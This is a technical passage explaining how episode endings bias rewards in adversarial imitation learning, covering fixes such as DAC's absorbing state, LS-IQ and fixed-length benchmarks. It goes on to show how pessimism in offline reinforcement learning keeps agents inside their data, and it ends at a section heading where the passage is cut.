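FAIRL, another adversarial method, uses the reward −ℓe^ℓ, where ℓ is again the log ratio of the expert's occupancy to the learner's. This reward is positive for every pair that the learner visits more often than the expert does, so an untrained learner should have a reason to stay alive. In the first round of Orsini and colleagues' study, FAIRL nevertheless did much worse than the other three formulas, and they dropped it from their main experiment. They suspect the exponential term is the cause, because it can produce enormous values when ℓ is large. Capping the rewards helped FAIRL significantly,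 which supports that explanation.

Demonstrations from people changed the ranking again. Orsini and colleagues had human recordings for two tasks, in which a robot hand opens a door or hammers in a nail. The imitator's episodes in these tasks always last 200 steps, so a positive or negative offset in the reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. AIRL's reward still did best with demonstrations from a trained program, but −log(1 − D) did best with the human ones.

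Orsini and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the human demonstrators and the learner. The demonstrators decided for themselves when they had finished, sometimes after more than 200 steps, so the learner may be unable to match the share of time they spent in each state. In theory, GAIL's reward minimises a bounded measure of mismatch, while AIRL's minimises an unbounded one that penalises the learner without limit for visiting a state the expert never visits. Orsini and colleagues stress that, with only two tasks, this is a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to prefer GAIL's reward that is unrelated to survival.

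### How a benchmark gives away the answer

The untrained discriminator succeeded because the Hopper's rule for ending an episode contains part of the solution. An imitator should have to learn from the demonstrations what counts as good behaviour, but in many benchmarks episode length already reveals it. In the grid example from *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of moves, so successful episodes are shorter and can be identified by length alone. Length also distinguishes successful episodes on the Hopper, where they are longer than failed ones.

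An algorithm can benefit from this leak by accident if the sign of its reward happens to suit the task. Which algorithm looks best therefore depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark consists of robots that must not fall, −log(1 − D) has an advantage because it is always positive and so rewards longer episodes.

Learning a reward for the absorbing state makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but episode endings still leak information about the task. According to the imitation library's documentation, this approach merely lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally well. The ending still shows when the agent failed, and the discriminator can now use that information directly. If the expert seldom falls, time spent in the absorbing state looks unlike the expert's behavior and receives little reward. The algorithms' scores may therefore still overstate how much they learned about walking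 from the demonstrations.

The documentation therefore strongly recommends evaluating imitation and reward learning only in environments where every episode has the same length. In a fixed-length version of the Hopper, a robot that fell would lie on the ground until step 1,000. A constant reward would give every policy the same return, so the robot would learn nothing from an untrained discriminator. The documentation calls the practice of fixing episode length common but not universal, and cites earlier work on learning from human preferences that did so for this reason.

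Fixed episode lengths stop the bias from affecting the score, but the bias is still in the algorithm. Its effects can return when someone uses that algorithm on a task with real endings, such as driving a car that can crash. A fixed-length benchmark is the better test of whether an agent has learned from its demonstrations. Researchers need tasks like the EarlyTerm pair, in which the right length differs, to find out what the agent will do when it can end an episode.

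### A search for better rewards

The experiments described so far date from 2018 to 2021, and all used reward formulas written by people. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose new ones. The search began with the three common formulas and FAIRL's. In each round, the model received pairs of existing formulas as code, with their scores, and wrote new formulas that combined or modified them. The researchers scored each formula by training an imitator with it and measuring the Wasserstein distance between the imitator's behaviour and the expert's. This distance is roughly the amount of shifting needed to turn one collection of state-action pairs into the other.

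The search tried 200 formulas in three hours on a miniature version of Space Invaders from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The best one was

r = ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1)

Since sigmoid(ℓ) is the discriminator's output D, this formula equals D³/(D² + (1 − D)²), which rises from 0 to 1 and so is never negative. The reward is 0.25 at D = 0.5 and only about 0.001 at D = 0.1, where GAIL's original reward is still 0.11. On the game used for the search, GAIL's reward was the best of the four starting formulas. The new formula brought the imitator 20% closer to the expert than GAIL's reward did and raised its score by 12.5%.

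Chirra and colleagues then compared all the formulas on robot tasks and the other MinAtar games. They fixed every robot episode at 1,000 steps but let episode length vary in the games, because fixing it significantly worsened performance. AIRL's reward did slightly better than GAIL's on the robot tasks, but both AIRL's reward and log D did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think this is likely because both give mostly negative rewards, so the agent gains by ending the game early. The results fit this explanation, but the games and robot tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

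Chirra and colleagues attribute their formula's success to its shape. During training, most of the learner's state-action pairs had an ℓ between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that came from nearly random behaviour. The new formula gives almost no reward in that tail, while GAIL still gives a noticeable amount. To check this explanation, they tested the formula's two components, sigmoid(ℓ) and ½(tanh ℓ + 1), separately. Both components stay between 0 and 1, as the full formula does, so they share any survival bias it has. Yet both did worse than the full formula, and sigmoid(ℓ) did worst.

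The advantage depends on other settings, as it did in the older studies. When the researchers constrained the discriminator with their usual method, the new formula averaged 0.85 of the expert's score across three MinAtar games, and GAIL's reward averaged 0.73. Without any constraint, GAIL's reward averaged 0.85 and the new formula 0.80.

None of these tests could have penalized a survival bias, because the robot episodes had a fixed length and the MinAtar games end when the player loses. In Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state task, the new formula would favor looping over going straight to the goal, as GAIL's original reward does. When the learner already copies the expert perfectly, each correct step earns a reward of 0.25, so with γ = 0.99 the direct path returns about 0.50 and a path with one loop returns about 0.74.

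## Repairs: learning what the end of an episode is worth

Changing the reward formula shifts an imitator's rewards but leaves the value that follows an episode's end at zero. Kostrikov and colleagues replace that zero with a learned value. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), also trains the discriminator on what comes after the end, so that it can score an ending like any other behaviour.

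### Adding the absorbing state to the data

DAC stores each episode as a list of transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. It changes the list as follows:

1. When an episode stops, the program checks whether the last state is terminal. If only the time limit stopped the episode, the program changes nothing.
2. If the state is terminal, the program redirects the last transition so that it leads to an absorbing state, s_a.
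3. It adds one more transition, from s_a back to s_a.
4. Every state carries an extra number, the indicator, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. All the other numbers that describe the absorbing state are 0.
5. The program treats the expert's recordings and the learner's episodes in the same way.
6. The discriminator trains on both, and its output for the absorbing state sets the reward there, r(s_a).

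The return from the last real step used to be r(s_T, a_T) alone. It now includes an endless series of learned rewards:

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

The learning algorithm needs no special rule for this. It moves its estimate for the absorbing state towards r(s_a) plus γ times that same estimate, and over many updates the estimate approaches the sum of the series. A programmer could also write the sum in directly:

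R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues tried this closed form and found it much less stable. A likely reason is that, at γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the discriminator's latest score for a single state by 99. If r(s_a) changes by 0.1 between two rounds of training, the value of every episode ending changes by 9.9 at once, whereas bootstrapping spreads the change over many updates.

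### Why looping stops paying

In the three-state task, looping no longer increases the return once the absorbing state is added. For a learner that already copies the expert, the direct path returns 69.3 under GAIL's original reward, and a path with one loop returns 68.6. These figures and the calculations that follow are not from Kostrikov and colleagues.

The gap exists only because the discriminator classifies the step back as non-expert. If D were 1/2 there too, both paths would return 69.3, so the Hopper could no longer learn to stay upright from an untrained discriminator.

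The result doesn't depend on the sign of the reward. With log D as the reward, every step has a reward of −0.69, and the expert's path returns −69.3. The learner could previously break a glass to escape a hundred more steps of penalties, but the penalties now continue at the same rate after the glass breaks. Finishing is therefore better than breaking the glass whenever D for breaking it is below 1/2, whereas before, D had to be below about 10⁻¹⁹.

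The discriminator can also correct a learner that has started to loop. Suppose the learner loops once in every episode. With the added transition, each expert episode has three transitions and each learner episode has five. An ideal discriminator gives D = 5/11 for steps from s₁, and 5/8 for both the step to the goal and the absorbing state. The corresponding rewards are 0.61 and 0.98. The direct path returns 97.7 and the looping path 96.4, so the advantage of finishing at once has roughly doubled, from 0.69 to 1.3. Without the absorbing state, the discriminator could never raise the reward for the goal step enough to correct the looping.

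### Two robot-arm tasks

A survival bias wouldn't hurt performance on the walking-robot tasks, so Kostrikov and colleagues built two tasks where it would, using a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks on a table. In the first, the arm has to reach a given block in as few frames as possible. In the second, it has to push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality, steering the gripper with a hand controller.

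With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 full demonstrations. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure, because that many demonstrations should have been plenty for such simple tasks. Once the absorbing state was added, the agent learned the tasks quickly, although the human demonstrations were noisy and not always optimal.

They also trained agents with AIRL's discriminator, with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. AIRL's reward can be negative, so the risk here was that agents would learn to end episodes early. They conclude that AIRL also needs the repair, but they show the comparison only as learning curves and give no numbers in the text. Orsini and colleagues' much larger study provides better evidence. With the absorbing state in place, AIRL's reward did best on every task whose demonstrations came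 from a trained program.

### What the recordings have to contain

DAC depends on a correct record of why each episode stopped. If a Hopper expert always runs until the time limit and the program records this correctly, the expert's data contain no absorbing state, and the discriminator learns that only the learner ever enters it. At D = 0.01, AIRL's reward is −4.6 per step, which totals about −460 after a fall. Falling, which stopped the penalties before DAC, therefore becomes the worst thing the robot can do.

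If the code treats the time limit as termination, every expert episode ends in the absorbing state, the same state that follows a fall. Once the learner reaches the limit as often as the expert does, the discriminator's output D is 1/2 in that state and AIRL's reward there is zero, so a fall no longer carries a lasting penalty.

Missing endings cause trouble in tasks that should end. Suppose a person demonstrates how to reach a block, but the recording software never marks the episode as finished. The discriminator's training data then includes the absorbing state only in the learner's episodes. Under −log(1 − D), the reward after finishing is close to zero, which brings back the original survival bias. Under AIRL's reward, it is strongly negative, which gives the learner an incentive to avoid the goal. The absence of endings is informative only if the expert did keep going, as on the Hopper.

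Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues describe this dependence as a drawback in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The repair needs access to the time limit, which the demonstrations do not supply, and it cannot work in an environment where no episode ends early.

### Landing a spacecraft with and without endings

Wang and colleagues tested the repair on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. A human expert gave ten demonstrations that scored 254 on average. In the standard game, an episode ends when the craft crashes, flies out of view or lands. GAIL scored 258 in this version. When only a successful landing ended the episode, its score dropped to −7. Adding the absorbing state raised the score to 110, with a standard deviation of 119 over 50 attempts.

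The repair helped considerably but left GAIL far short of the expert. A simple preference for long episodes doesn't fully explain the drop from 258 to −7. Landing ended the episode in both versions, so that preference should have kept the craft in the air in both. Wang and colleagues point out that crashes also end the episode in the standard game, which teaches the agent to avoid them. That explains why it learned to fly safely there, but not why it landed.

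In a third version, every episode ran to the time limit. This is the simplest repair, but it requires a simulator that keeps running after a crash, and a real spacecraft or robot may not be able to continue. DAC gets the same effect by editing the stored data.

GAIL still landed only from some starting positions and hovered over the landing site in others. Of GAIL and a variant with a reward between 0 and 1, one averaged 170 and the other −69, but the paper's two tables are inconsistent about which was which. Wang and colleagues call the hovering a survival bias, but the episode length was fixed, so the craft could not prolong an episode by staying in the air. Their own measurements suggest a different cause. When the craft was on the ground at the goal, GAIL's learned reward for switching off the engines was only slightly higher than for other actions. Fixing the episode length removes the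 incentive to prolong an episode, but it does not widen this small difference in reward.

To address that weakness, they multiply the discriminator's reward by a second score, which is close to 1 for state-action pairs like the expert's and close to 0 for others. To compute the score, they train one neural network on the expert's data to predict the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is small near the expert's data and large elsewhere, so it indicates how unfamiliar a pair is. With this score, the agent got 261 when only landing ended the episode and 238 when nothing did. A version with the bounded reward got 252 and 257 in the same two settings.

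The combined reward is still never negative, and agents using it alternated between hovering and landing during training. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the survival bias as only partly solved. In the three-state task, their reward would still favour the loop, because the step back earns about zero and causes only a short delay.

### Tasks that can end well or badly

In DAC, every episode that ends goes to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues object that the agent may then learn to end the episode without learning how to end it well. If most of the return comes from the absorbing state, good and bad endings have nearly the same return.

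The difference can be small. In the three-state task, with GAIL's original reward and a perfect imitator, finishing correctly returns 69.3. Ending the episode with a wrong action returns 68.6, because the agent loses one step's reward and then collects the same endless series. The ranking is right, but a 1% error in the value estimates would be enough to hide it. The difference is larger with AIRL's reward, which Kostrikov and colleagues use in their pseudocode. The absorbing state is then worth zero to a perfect imitator, and a wrong last action with D = 0.01 lowers the return by 4.6.

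Jena and colleagues propose dropping the absorbing state and using AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), as a neutral reward. They compared this with the other options in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue one ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the agent can reach the goal or step into lava. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

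| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is close to the 25% an agent would get by opening doors at random. This matches the objection's prediction that the agent would learn to end the episode but learn little about which door to use. The discriminator had enough information for a better result, since the same demonstrations gave 93% with log D.

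However, the evidence against DAC is weaker than it appears in the table. Jena and colleagues tested their own version, which discards old experience after each update, whereas the original reuses it. They noticed that their version learned slowly and suspected that the terminal reward was hard to learn. The neutral reward's lead over log D is also small. Each percentage is based on 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, so the difference between 97% and 93% is about two episodes.

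The tasks also made early stopping less of a problem for log D, because the expert needed only about ten steps and the incentive to stop early grows with the number of steps left.

The neutral reward depends on the learner finding enough expert-like behaviour to earn positive rewards before it learns to quit. That is plausible in a small grid. But Wang and Li found that learners trained with this reward scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where an untrained robot falls almost at once. They say the earlier evidence for both repairs may be one-sided because it came from tasks with particular difficulties rather than standard control benchmarks.

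Jena and colleagues also object that DAC requires changes to the environment, which may be impossible when the programmer has only a fixed interface to it. But DAC's published procedure edits transitions after the episode ends, so it needs only a reliable signal of why the episode stopped. Programmers could also keep a description of the final state in the absorbing state instead of setting the absorbing state to zero. The discriminator could then tell an open red door from an open blue one throughout the series.

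### Methods that never write down a reward

Some later imitation methods learn the values of actions directly, without learning a separate reward. When they need a reward, they compute it as the value of an action minus γ times the value of the next state. What an ending is worth then depends on the next-state value they use when the episode ends.

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, fits such values so that the learner's distribution of state-action pairs matches the expert's. The derivation assumes an environment that never terminates, and it determines the implied reward only up to an added constant. The paper drops this constant because it makes no difference in an endless task, but it can matter greatly in a task that ends. The experiments avoid the problem by treating absorbing states much as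 DAC does. The paper mentions this only in one sentence of an appendix, so anyone who implemented the main text alone would leave it out.

IQ-Learn, another method of this kind, keeps the usual value of zero for the end of an episode. According to *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023), its training amounts to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with two fixed rewards, one for the expert's steps and a lower one for the learner's. With the paper's standard weighting, these can be +1 and −1. When a learner's step ends the episode, IQ-Learn pulls the value of that step towards −1. But a learner that continues can collect −1 repeatedly, for a discounted total as low as −100 at γ = 0.99, so a crash can be penalized far less than continuing.

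LS-IQ restores the missing rewards with the closed form, setting the value of the absorbing state to r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is +1 if the ending came from the expert's data and −1 if it came from the learner's. With γ = 0.99, a learner's crash is now worth −100. The formula was unstable in DAC, where r(s_a) changed with every update of the discriminator, but the two rewards in LS-IQ are constant.

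Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the change on a simple task in which a point has to reach a green area in the middle of a plane. Entering a red area ends the episode, and the expert never goes there. The agent did not reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's rule for endings, but it solved the task with the new rule.

On simulated robots, IQ-Learn in its direct form did poorly on Hopper, Walker2d and a model of the Atlas humanoid, all of which can easily fall. It did better on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes nearly always ran to full length. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that the cause is the value of zero assigned to absorbing states, and these results are consistent with that. LS-IQ's better scores on these robots are less direct evidence, since the method also limits value estimates to the possible range and changes the targets for expert data.

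That last change can undo part of the repair. To stabilize training, LS-IQ pulls the value of every expert step towards the maximum, +100, whether or not the episode ends there. Al-Hafez and colleagues say that this adds a bias towards expert data and that only intuition justifies it, though it improved performance greatly.

In the three-state task, the bias could make looping look better than finishing, though this calculation is not the paper's. When the learner copies the expert perfectly, the step to the goal has targets of +100 and −100, which average to 0. The step from s₁ has targets of +100 and −1, which average to 49.5. Stepping back from s₂ would then be worth −1 + 0.99 × 49.5, or about 48, compared with 0 for finishing. Without the fixed target, the step from s₁ would average 0 and stepping back would be worth −1.

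The fixed target has the advantage that the expert's recordings no longer need to mark their endings, but the learner's episodes still do. If the software reports a time limit as a termination, LS-IQ assigns −100 to the learner's last step even if the robot never fell.

SQIL, an older and simpler method, also uses fixed rewards of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's. Neither is negative, so if the software gives endings a value of zero, ending an episode can never be better than continuing it. Applying the closed form to SQIL would make an expert's ending worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, and leave a learner's ending at zero.

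Recent work applies these repairs in harder settings. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train drones to navigate at high speed by camera, and makes the handling of absorbing states a distinct part of its method. The correction in *Arrive and Survive* (2026) extends the idea to goal-reaching agents that learn without demonstrations.

Konstantinidis and colleagues use an adjustable reward offset for simulated drivers, which needs no absorbing state. However, choosing the target for the average reward also determines how strongly the reward favors continuing. A large positive offset is safe in their simulator because early endings are always failures. In the robot-arm tasks, where the agent should finish quickly, the same offset could keep it from finishing.

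## How pessimism keeps an offline agent inside its data

Discriminator-Actor-Critic and LS-IQ give the end of an episode a learned or calculated value instead of the usual zero. An offline agent has a broader version of this problem because it needs a value for everything missing from its dataset. Pessimistic methods assume these values are close to the worst possible, which gives the agent a reason to stay within its data, largely regardless of the reward.

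### Why unrecorded actions look good

When they bootstrap, many algorithms set the next state's value to the highest estimate among all actions available there, including some that never appear in the data for that state.

Suppose a recorded action is worth 5 and the algorithm has estimated it correctly. An unrecorded action is worth 2, but the neural network estimates it at 8. The algorithm uses the 8 and passes it back to every state that leads there. An online agent would soon try the action, receive about 2 and correct the estimate. An offline agent never receives that correction, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Taking the maximum also makes the errors worse, because among many unrecorded actions it tends to select those whose values are most overestimated.

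Agents that learn by trial and error often benefit from optimism, because overrating unfamiliar actions leads them to try those actions and collect data that correct the estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as the reverse strategy, in which the algorithm lowers its estimates where it has little data. The agent may miss an excellent action that isn't in its dataset, but it needs much less coverage from that dataset. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the guarantees for methods without pessimism require data that cover every policy the learner might consider. A pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well.

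### Ways to build pessimism in

The most direct way to keep an offline agent inside its data is to subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, with larger penalties for actions recorded less often. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), does this. In Li and colleagues' version, the penalty is β/√n, where n is the number of times the data contain the action in that state and β sets the strength, so an action recorded once loses β and one recorded a hundred times loses 0.1β. An action that was never recorded gets the lowest value the algorithm allows.

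Conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies pessimism while fitting the values, by lowering the estimates for actions that the current policy favours and raising those for recorded actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, the resulting estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on its true value.

Two other algorithms use an adversary. The critic, the network that estimates values, looks for the least flattering estimate of the policy that still roughly fits the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy then maximises that estimate. In Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration (PSPI), from *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the critic makes the policy's total value as low as the data permit. In ATAC, from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it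 minimises the policy's advantage over the recorded behaviour,

average over the data of f(s, π) − f(s, a)

where f(s, π) is the critic's value for the policy's own choice in state s and f(s, a) is its value for the recorded action. Both critics also pay a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for values that conflict with the data. A small β leaves the critic freer to be pessimistic. Where there are no data there is nothing to conflict with, so the critic can go as low as its permitted range.

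Implicit Q-learning (IQL) stays close to recorded behaviour and never uses the value of an unrecorded action during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) estimates a state's value with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. Suppose the data contain two actions in a state equally often, one worth 0 and the other 10. The ordinary average is 5, but the expectile with its parameter τ set to 0.9 is 9, because falling short of the higher value counts nine times as heavily as exceeding the lower one. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the value of the best recorded action. IQL then copies recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones.

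The Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) does not estimate values. It is a sequence model, like those behind language models, that predicts the next action from the recent past and a desired return. Li and colleagues included it in their experiments as an unconventional case because it has no explicit pessimism to adjust.

### A loop and an exit

A small example shows how pessimism can outweigh a reward. Of its calculations, only the formula for the floor comes from Li and colleagues.

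Let γ be 0.9 and let every step have a reward of −1. From its starting state, the agent can take either of two recorded actions. "Loop" leads back to the same state. "Exit" leads to a state where the recording stopped, so the data contain no action from there. Nothing marks that state as terminal (a mark would give it a value of zero), and the algorithm values its unknown future at −20. The two actions are worth

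loop: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10

exit: −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19

The agent keeps looping, although every step brings a penalty and looping never ends.

The −20 is the floor that Li and colleagues set for ATAC and PSPI, which is 2/(1 − γ) times the lower of −1 and the lowest reward. It is twice the value of receiving the lowest recorded reward forever, and equals the value of an absorbing state with a reward of −2 on every step. In this example, any value below −10 for the unknown future would keep the agent in the loop.

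The choice hardly depends on the reward. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, looping is worth at least −10 and exiting at most 1 − 18 = −17. The agent would therefore still loop if the rewards were zeros, random numbers in that range or the negatives of the true ones.

Pessimism no longer keeps the agent in the loop if leaving takes long enough. Suppose the exit leads into a corridor where every step has zero reward and the data end only at the far end. If the corridor is seven steps long, the unknown future beyond it is worth 0.9⁷ × (−20), or about −9.6, at the moment of choice. That is better than looping at −10, so the agent takes the corridor. A floor of −100 would keep it in the loop until the corridor was 22 steps long. Discounting shrinks a distant penalty, so a fixed amount of pessimism can outweigh only a limited advantage from leaving.

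### A constraint that nobody wrote down

Li and colleagues show more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem, even though its code contains no such constraint.

Let r be the reward in the dataset, which may be wrong. Let c(s,a) be a cost of 1 for any state-action pair outside the data support and 0 for any pair inside it. Write V_r(π) for the expected discounted total of r under a policy π, and V_c(π) for the same total of c. The problem is to

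maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Since the cost is never negative, the constraint means the policy must never leave the data support. In the example, looping has V_c = 0, while exiting has V_c = 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 if the agent never returns to recorded pairs. The exit action has zero cost because it is in the data, but costs begin one step later, when every available action is unrecorded.

Call the best policy that stays inside the data π_in and the policy that the algorithm learns π̂. The proposition says that, for a chosen tolerance δ and a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, with high probability

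V_r(π_in) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε

V_c(π̂) ≤ δ + κ(δ) + ε

Here ε stands for errors that vanish as the dataset grows, and κ(δ), the incentive to leave the data, is the most that a policy could add to its return under the given reward if it were allowed a cost of δ. So π̂ does almost as well on the given reward as the best policy that stays inside the data, and it rarely leaves the data itself.

The guarantee concerns the reward in the dataset. For π̂ to do well at the true task, the data must have what Li and colleagues call a positive data bias, meaning that policies that stay inside the data also do well at that task.

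### How pessimistic is pessimistic enough

The condition on the algorithm is called admissibility. Take all the reward functions that agree with r wherever there are data. Elsewhere they may take any value between −R and 1. Nothing in the dataset can distinguish these rewards from one another. An algorithm is R-admissible if the one policy it learns does nearly as well, under every one of them, as any policy that the data cover:

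max over r̄ of [V_r̄(π) − V_r̄(π̂)] ≤ E(π, μ)

In this formula, r̄ ranges over the rewards that agree with the data, π is the comparison policy, and μ is the data distribution. The bound E(π, μ) must shrink to zero as the dataset grows, if the data cover π. A larger R makes the test harder because it includes rewards that make unrecorded actions more disastrous.

The proof picks out one of these rewards, which punishes leaving:

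r − (λ + 1)c

The number λ is a price for each unit of cost. Inside the data, c is zero and this reward equals r, so an admissible algorithm must do well under it too. The policy π_in never pays the price. Comparing it with π̂ gives

V_r(π_in) − V_r(π̂) + (λ + 1)V_c(π̂) ≤ ε

The last term on the left cannot be negative, so the difference between the first two terms is at most ε, which is the proposition's guarantee about the reward.

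To limit how often π̂ leaves, the proof must show that π̂ cannot earn enough extra reward outside the data to offset the penalty for leaving. It sets λ to the Lagrange multiplier of a relaxed problem that allows V_c to be as large as δ. With a penalty of λ per unit of V_c, no policy can outperform π_in by more than κ(δ). The punishing reward subtracts λ + 1 per unit, and nothing offsets the additional 1. V_c(π̂) can therefore be no larger than about κ(δ), which is within the stated bound.

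The required penalty is at most K/δ, where K is an upper limit on κ and δ is the tolerance. Since r can be as low as −1, the punishing reward can be as low as −(K/δ + 2), so the algorithm has to be admissible for R = K/δ + 2. With K = 10, a tolerance of 1 requires R = 12 and a tolerance of 0.1 requires R = 102.

This is much more pessimism than the floor in the loop example provides. For ATAC and PSPI, Li and colleagues prove R-admissibility when the critic's values can go as low as −R/(1 − γ). The floor they used in practice, −2/(1 − γ), gives R = 2. That meets the proposition's condition when every reward is zero, because leaving then gains nothing and K is 0. When the rewards make leaving attractive, the proposition requires more pessimism. The condition is a sufficient one, so an agent may well stay inside its data with less pessimism, but the proof does not guarantee it.

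### Which algorithms the proof covers

Li and colleagues show that nine existing algorithms are admissible. Some of these first learn a model, a simulator of the environment fitted to the data, and the others don't use one.

| Source of pessimism | No learned model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary that picks the worst estimate | ATAC, PSPI | ARMOR, CPPO |
| Penalty for rare actions | VI-LCB | MOPO |
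| Exclusion of rare actions | PPI, PQI | MOReL |

MOReL uses an absorbing state that most closely resembles those in imitation learning. Whenever the agent takes an action that the data cover too thinly, the learned simulator sends it to this added state, where it receives a large negative reward forever. The programmer fixes the state's value so that entering it is always a bad choice, whereas DAC's discriminator learns the value of its absorbing state.

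The proofs for several of these algorithms apply to slightly altered versions. The original VI-LCB assumes rewards that are never negative, and MOReL and MOPO assume that the reward function is known, so Li and colleagues adapt them. For MOPO they only sketch the argument. Halving the error bound takes about four times as much data for VI-LCB, eight times for ATAC and sixteen times for MOReL, though Li and colleagues don't claim that these rates are the best possible.

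CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer are not on the list. IQL shows why staying close to recorded actions may not be enough. In the loop example, both actions are in the data, so either is available to IQL. To value the exit, IQL needs a value for the state where the recording stopped. No recorded action starts from that state, so training never sets its value, and IQL uses whatever its network outputs.

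### The lava and the key

Behaviour cloning also stays close to recorded actions, but it doesn't look ahead. Li and colleagues show what this can lead to in a five-by-five grid world, where an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. The true reward is +1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action, except that staying at the key gives 0. An episode lasts 20 steps.

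The dataset's 500 episodes are 100 copies of one perfect run to the key and 400 copies of one run into the lava. Recording stopped as soon as the agent touched lava, and would also have stopped one step early for any run that had not reached the key. Only the successful runs last all 20 steps, because the key is an absorbing state where the agent can stay.

Behaviour cloning took the most common recorded action in each state, walked into the lava and scored −1.19. PEVI reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible result, whether the rewards were true, zero, random or negated.

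With negated rewards, touching the lava earns +1 and reaching the key earns −1, so the agent's choice seems to go against its rewards. PEVI works backwards from the last step. The calculation here assumes three settings that the paper does not specify: β is 1, the fifth action of the bad run enters the lava, and the two routes share no moves.

- The route to the key earns 8 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.92. It also incurs twenty penalties of 1/√100, a total of −2. Its value is about −2.9.
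- The route to the lava earns 4 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.04 and incurs five penalties of 1/√400, a total of −0.25. It then reaches a state with no recorded actions, which PEVI values at −17 by the paper's formula. Its value is about −16.2.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the −17. Li and colleagues point out that the penalties for rare actions were not needed, because the grid has no randomness. The effect came from the low value given to states where the recording had stopped.

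Every action behaviour cloning took on its way to the lava was in the dataset. It failed because it chose the run that was four times as common and ignored where the recording stopped. With 400 good runs and 100 bad ones, it would have reached the key. PEVI would still have made the same choice, since that depended mainly on which route had a recorded continuation. Li and colleagues note that cloning needs stronger conditions to stay inside the data, such as complete recordings without interventions or timeouts.

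The grid world illustrates the mechanism but is a weak test of it, because the dataset contains only one way to last 20 steps, which is also optimal. If the only full-length run had led to an empty corner, the PEVI agent with zero rewards would have gone there.

### What the proof assumes and leaves out

The proposition is useful only if some policy can stay inside the data. Li and colleagues ensure this with a common assumption called single-policy concentrability. For every state-action pair, the optimal policy's visit frequency divided by the pair's frequency in the data must stay below some finite limit. The data may come from poor policies and omit most of what is possible, but they must include every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits.

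If the example had no loop, no policy could satisfy the constraint and the proposition would not apply. A pessimistic agent would still put off leaving the recorded data for as long as it could. With a reward of −1 per step and k recorded steps before the recording stops, the total is −10 − 10 × 0.9^k, which is −19 for one step and about −13.5 for ten.

The proof also assumes that the temptation κ(δ) shrinks to zero along with δ. This always holds in tasks with a fixed number of steps H, but it can fail in endless tasks, roughly when no finite stretch of behaviour is enough to tell whether a policy will leave the data. With H steps and rewards between −1 and 1, two policies' returns differ by at most 2H, while a policy that is certain to leave the data incurs a penalty of at least 1. Multiplying the penalty by 2H + 1 therefore makes leaving worse than staying. For the 20-step grid world,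 this multiplier is 41.

The proofs of admissibility cover only finite sets of states and actions, where it is clear whether the data contain a given state-action pair. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so which pairs count as inside the data depends on how a neural network generalises from nearby examples.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis ignores how hard it may be to find a policy that stays inside the data. The low value of an unknown state has to propagate back, one update at a time, to the decision that led there. Suppose returns can be as large as 100, γ is 0.99, the floor is −200, and the recording stops 500 steps after a bad choice. Discounting reduces the floor's effect on the value of that choice to about −1.3, which an ordinary error in the network's estimates could easily hide.

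## When wrong rewards still produce good policies

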